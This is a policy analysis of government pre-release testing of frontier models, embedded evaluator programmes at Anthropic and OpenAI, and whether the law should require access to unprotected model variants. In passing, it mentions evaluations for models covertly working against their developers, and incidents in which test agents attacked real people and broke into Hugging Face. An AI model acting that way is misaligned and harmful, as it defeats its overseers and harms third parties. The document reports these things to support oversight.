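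In September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A US official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

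This isn't an unreasonable aim for models that can find unknown flaws in software, but the companies were releasing models quickly. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. Once a model is on sale, the institute can presumably use the public version like any other customer, but it loses the unprotected version and the chance to find faults before release. It lost more with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic told the institute that the model was available only to a set of US organisations.

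The request didn't stop all British testing. In September, UK AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that it was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of the US policy.

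UK AISI evidently kept its access to OpenAI's models, since by December it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra as well. It is less clear whether it ever received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the announcement did not name every model. Narayan would not promise that the arrangement was permanent, because Britain relies on someone else's technology.

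### The September pledges on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators and giving them access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this commitment. Both companies have since started programmes, on quite different terms.

Anthropic was the first company to give an outside evaluator employee-level access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. Since Anthropic's staff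 use helpful-only models in their risk assessments, METR can presumably use them too.

That is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

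OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has four assessors, each with a defined task:

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
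| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and evaluation, alerts about misaligned behaviour |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Staff on site for six weeks |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | The models' internals |

Goodfire's work is notable because Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that no external evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. But the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that this looks a lot like contract work, though Goodfire also plans to publish findings.

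Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors and that they can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

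Apollo Research has better terms for publication than for access. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information but can't ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

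Mowshowitz concludes that the programme is valuable and plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under September's White House accord, but does not meet Altman's promise. This seems right, since an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues about one project would not have normal employee access. Anthropic has come much closer to meeting its own pledge, though so far for only one evaluator.

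These programmes mostly examine whether models behave as their developers intend. They don't replace the red teams that test safeguards against misuse, and OpenAI's list doesn't guarantee anyone a helpful-only model.

### The case for requiring access

Developers currently decide whether outsiders may test an unprotected variant. Those who want a legal duty can argue as follows:

1. Safeguards can hide a dangerous ability from a tester who has only the protected product.
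2. Developers can overlook such abilities, and outsiders with other methods would find some of them.
3. A company that stands to lose from a bad result should not choose who looks for it or which version they get.
4. Under voluntary access, the company chooses both.
5. The law should therefore require developers to give unprotected variants to independent evaluators.

The first premise is secure, as Fable 5.1's cyber evaluations showed.

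There is less direct evidence for the second. UK AISI found configuration faults that OpenAI had missed in its safeguards, but finding a hidden ability is a different task. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders bring different expertise and can expose blind spots. That is plausible, especially in a field like virology, where a government may know things about weapons that a company doesn't.

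The third premise is familiar in other industries. US regulators, for example, crash-test cars themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they have selected, and proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding. "Entirely" slightly overstates the problem because government institutes also evaluate models, but they too need the developer's consent.

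Anthropic's choice of Accenture shows the difficulty of finding independent evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. Accenture may well meet that standard, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

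The fourth premise matters even if most developers cooperate. Suppose 20 new models appear in a year, two have a dangerous ability nobody has noticed, and developers share unprotected variants of 18. If developers withhold two at random, outsiders have about an 81% chance of testing both dangerous models. If developers withhold the two that worry them most, outsiders may test neither dangerous model, even with access to 90% of the models. A legal duty would help most with the few models that developers would rather not share.

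### The case for leaving it to developers

The opposing argument also has several steps:

1. An unprotected variant is more dangerous to share than the product.
2. A legal duty would put it in more hands, including some the developer would not have trusted.
3. Testing takes staff time and can delay a release.
4. Developers already share these variants with testers they trust.
5. A duty would therefore add risk and cost for little benefit.

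The first step is true, and the second is hard to dismiss after July's incident at UK AISI. If a well-funded government institute can let agents attack real people, a smaller evaluator could do worse. Having developers host the model themselves, which is the usual reply, does little about an agent that acts outside its task.

Keeping the models in-house wouldn't have prevented such accidents either, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own evaluations. The incidents are a good reason for strict containment rules that cover everyone who runs an unprotected model, including the developer. They are a weaker reason to exclude outsiders, though more test sites mean more chances for a mistake.

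Charnock and colleagues point out that companies often volunteer for external assessments, so the benefits may outweigh the burden. But this suggests that companies gain from tests whose terms they choose, and they might not gain from tests on someone else's terms. The delay could also be significant, since four weeks is about a third of the time between Anthropic's releases of Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September. However, much of the testing can run alongside the developer's own, and a duty could exempt minor updates.

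The fourth step is the weakest. Three of the eight companies in the 2025 index mentioned no external testing, and testers can lose access for reasons unrelated to trust, as UK AISI did with Mythos 5.1.

On balance, there is a good case for a narrow duty. A developer that can't rule out a severe biological or cyber capability in its model would have to let at least one evaluator it did not choose use a version with no safeguards, kept on the developer's servers. Extending the duty to every model and every qualified applicant would add a good deal of risk and yield much less information.

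Evaluators would also need the ordinary version for comparison, even under a narrow duty, and the law would have to settle who may publish the results. Even if CAISI had every unprotected model in the country, the public would learn nothing from its tests while the order to stop publishing remained in force.
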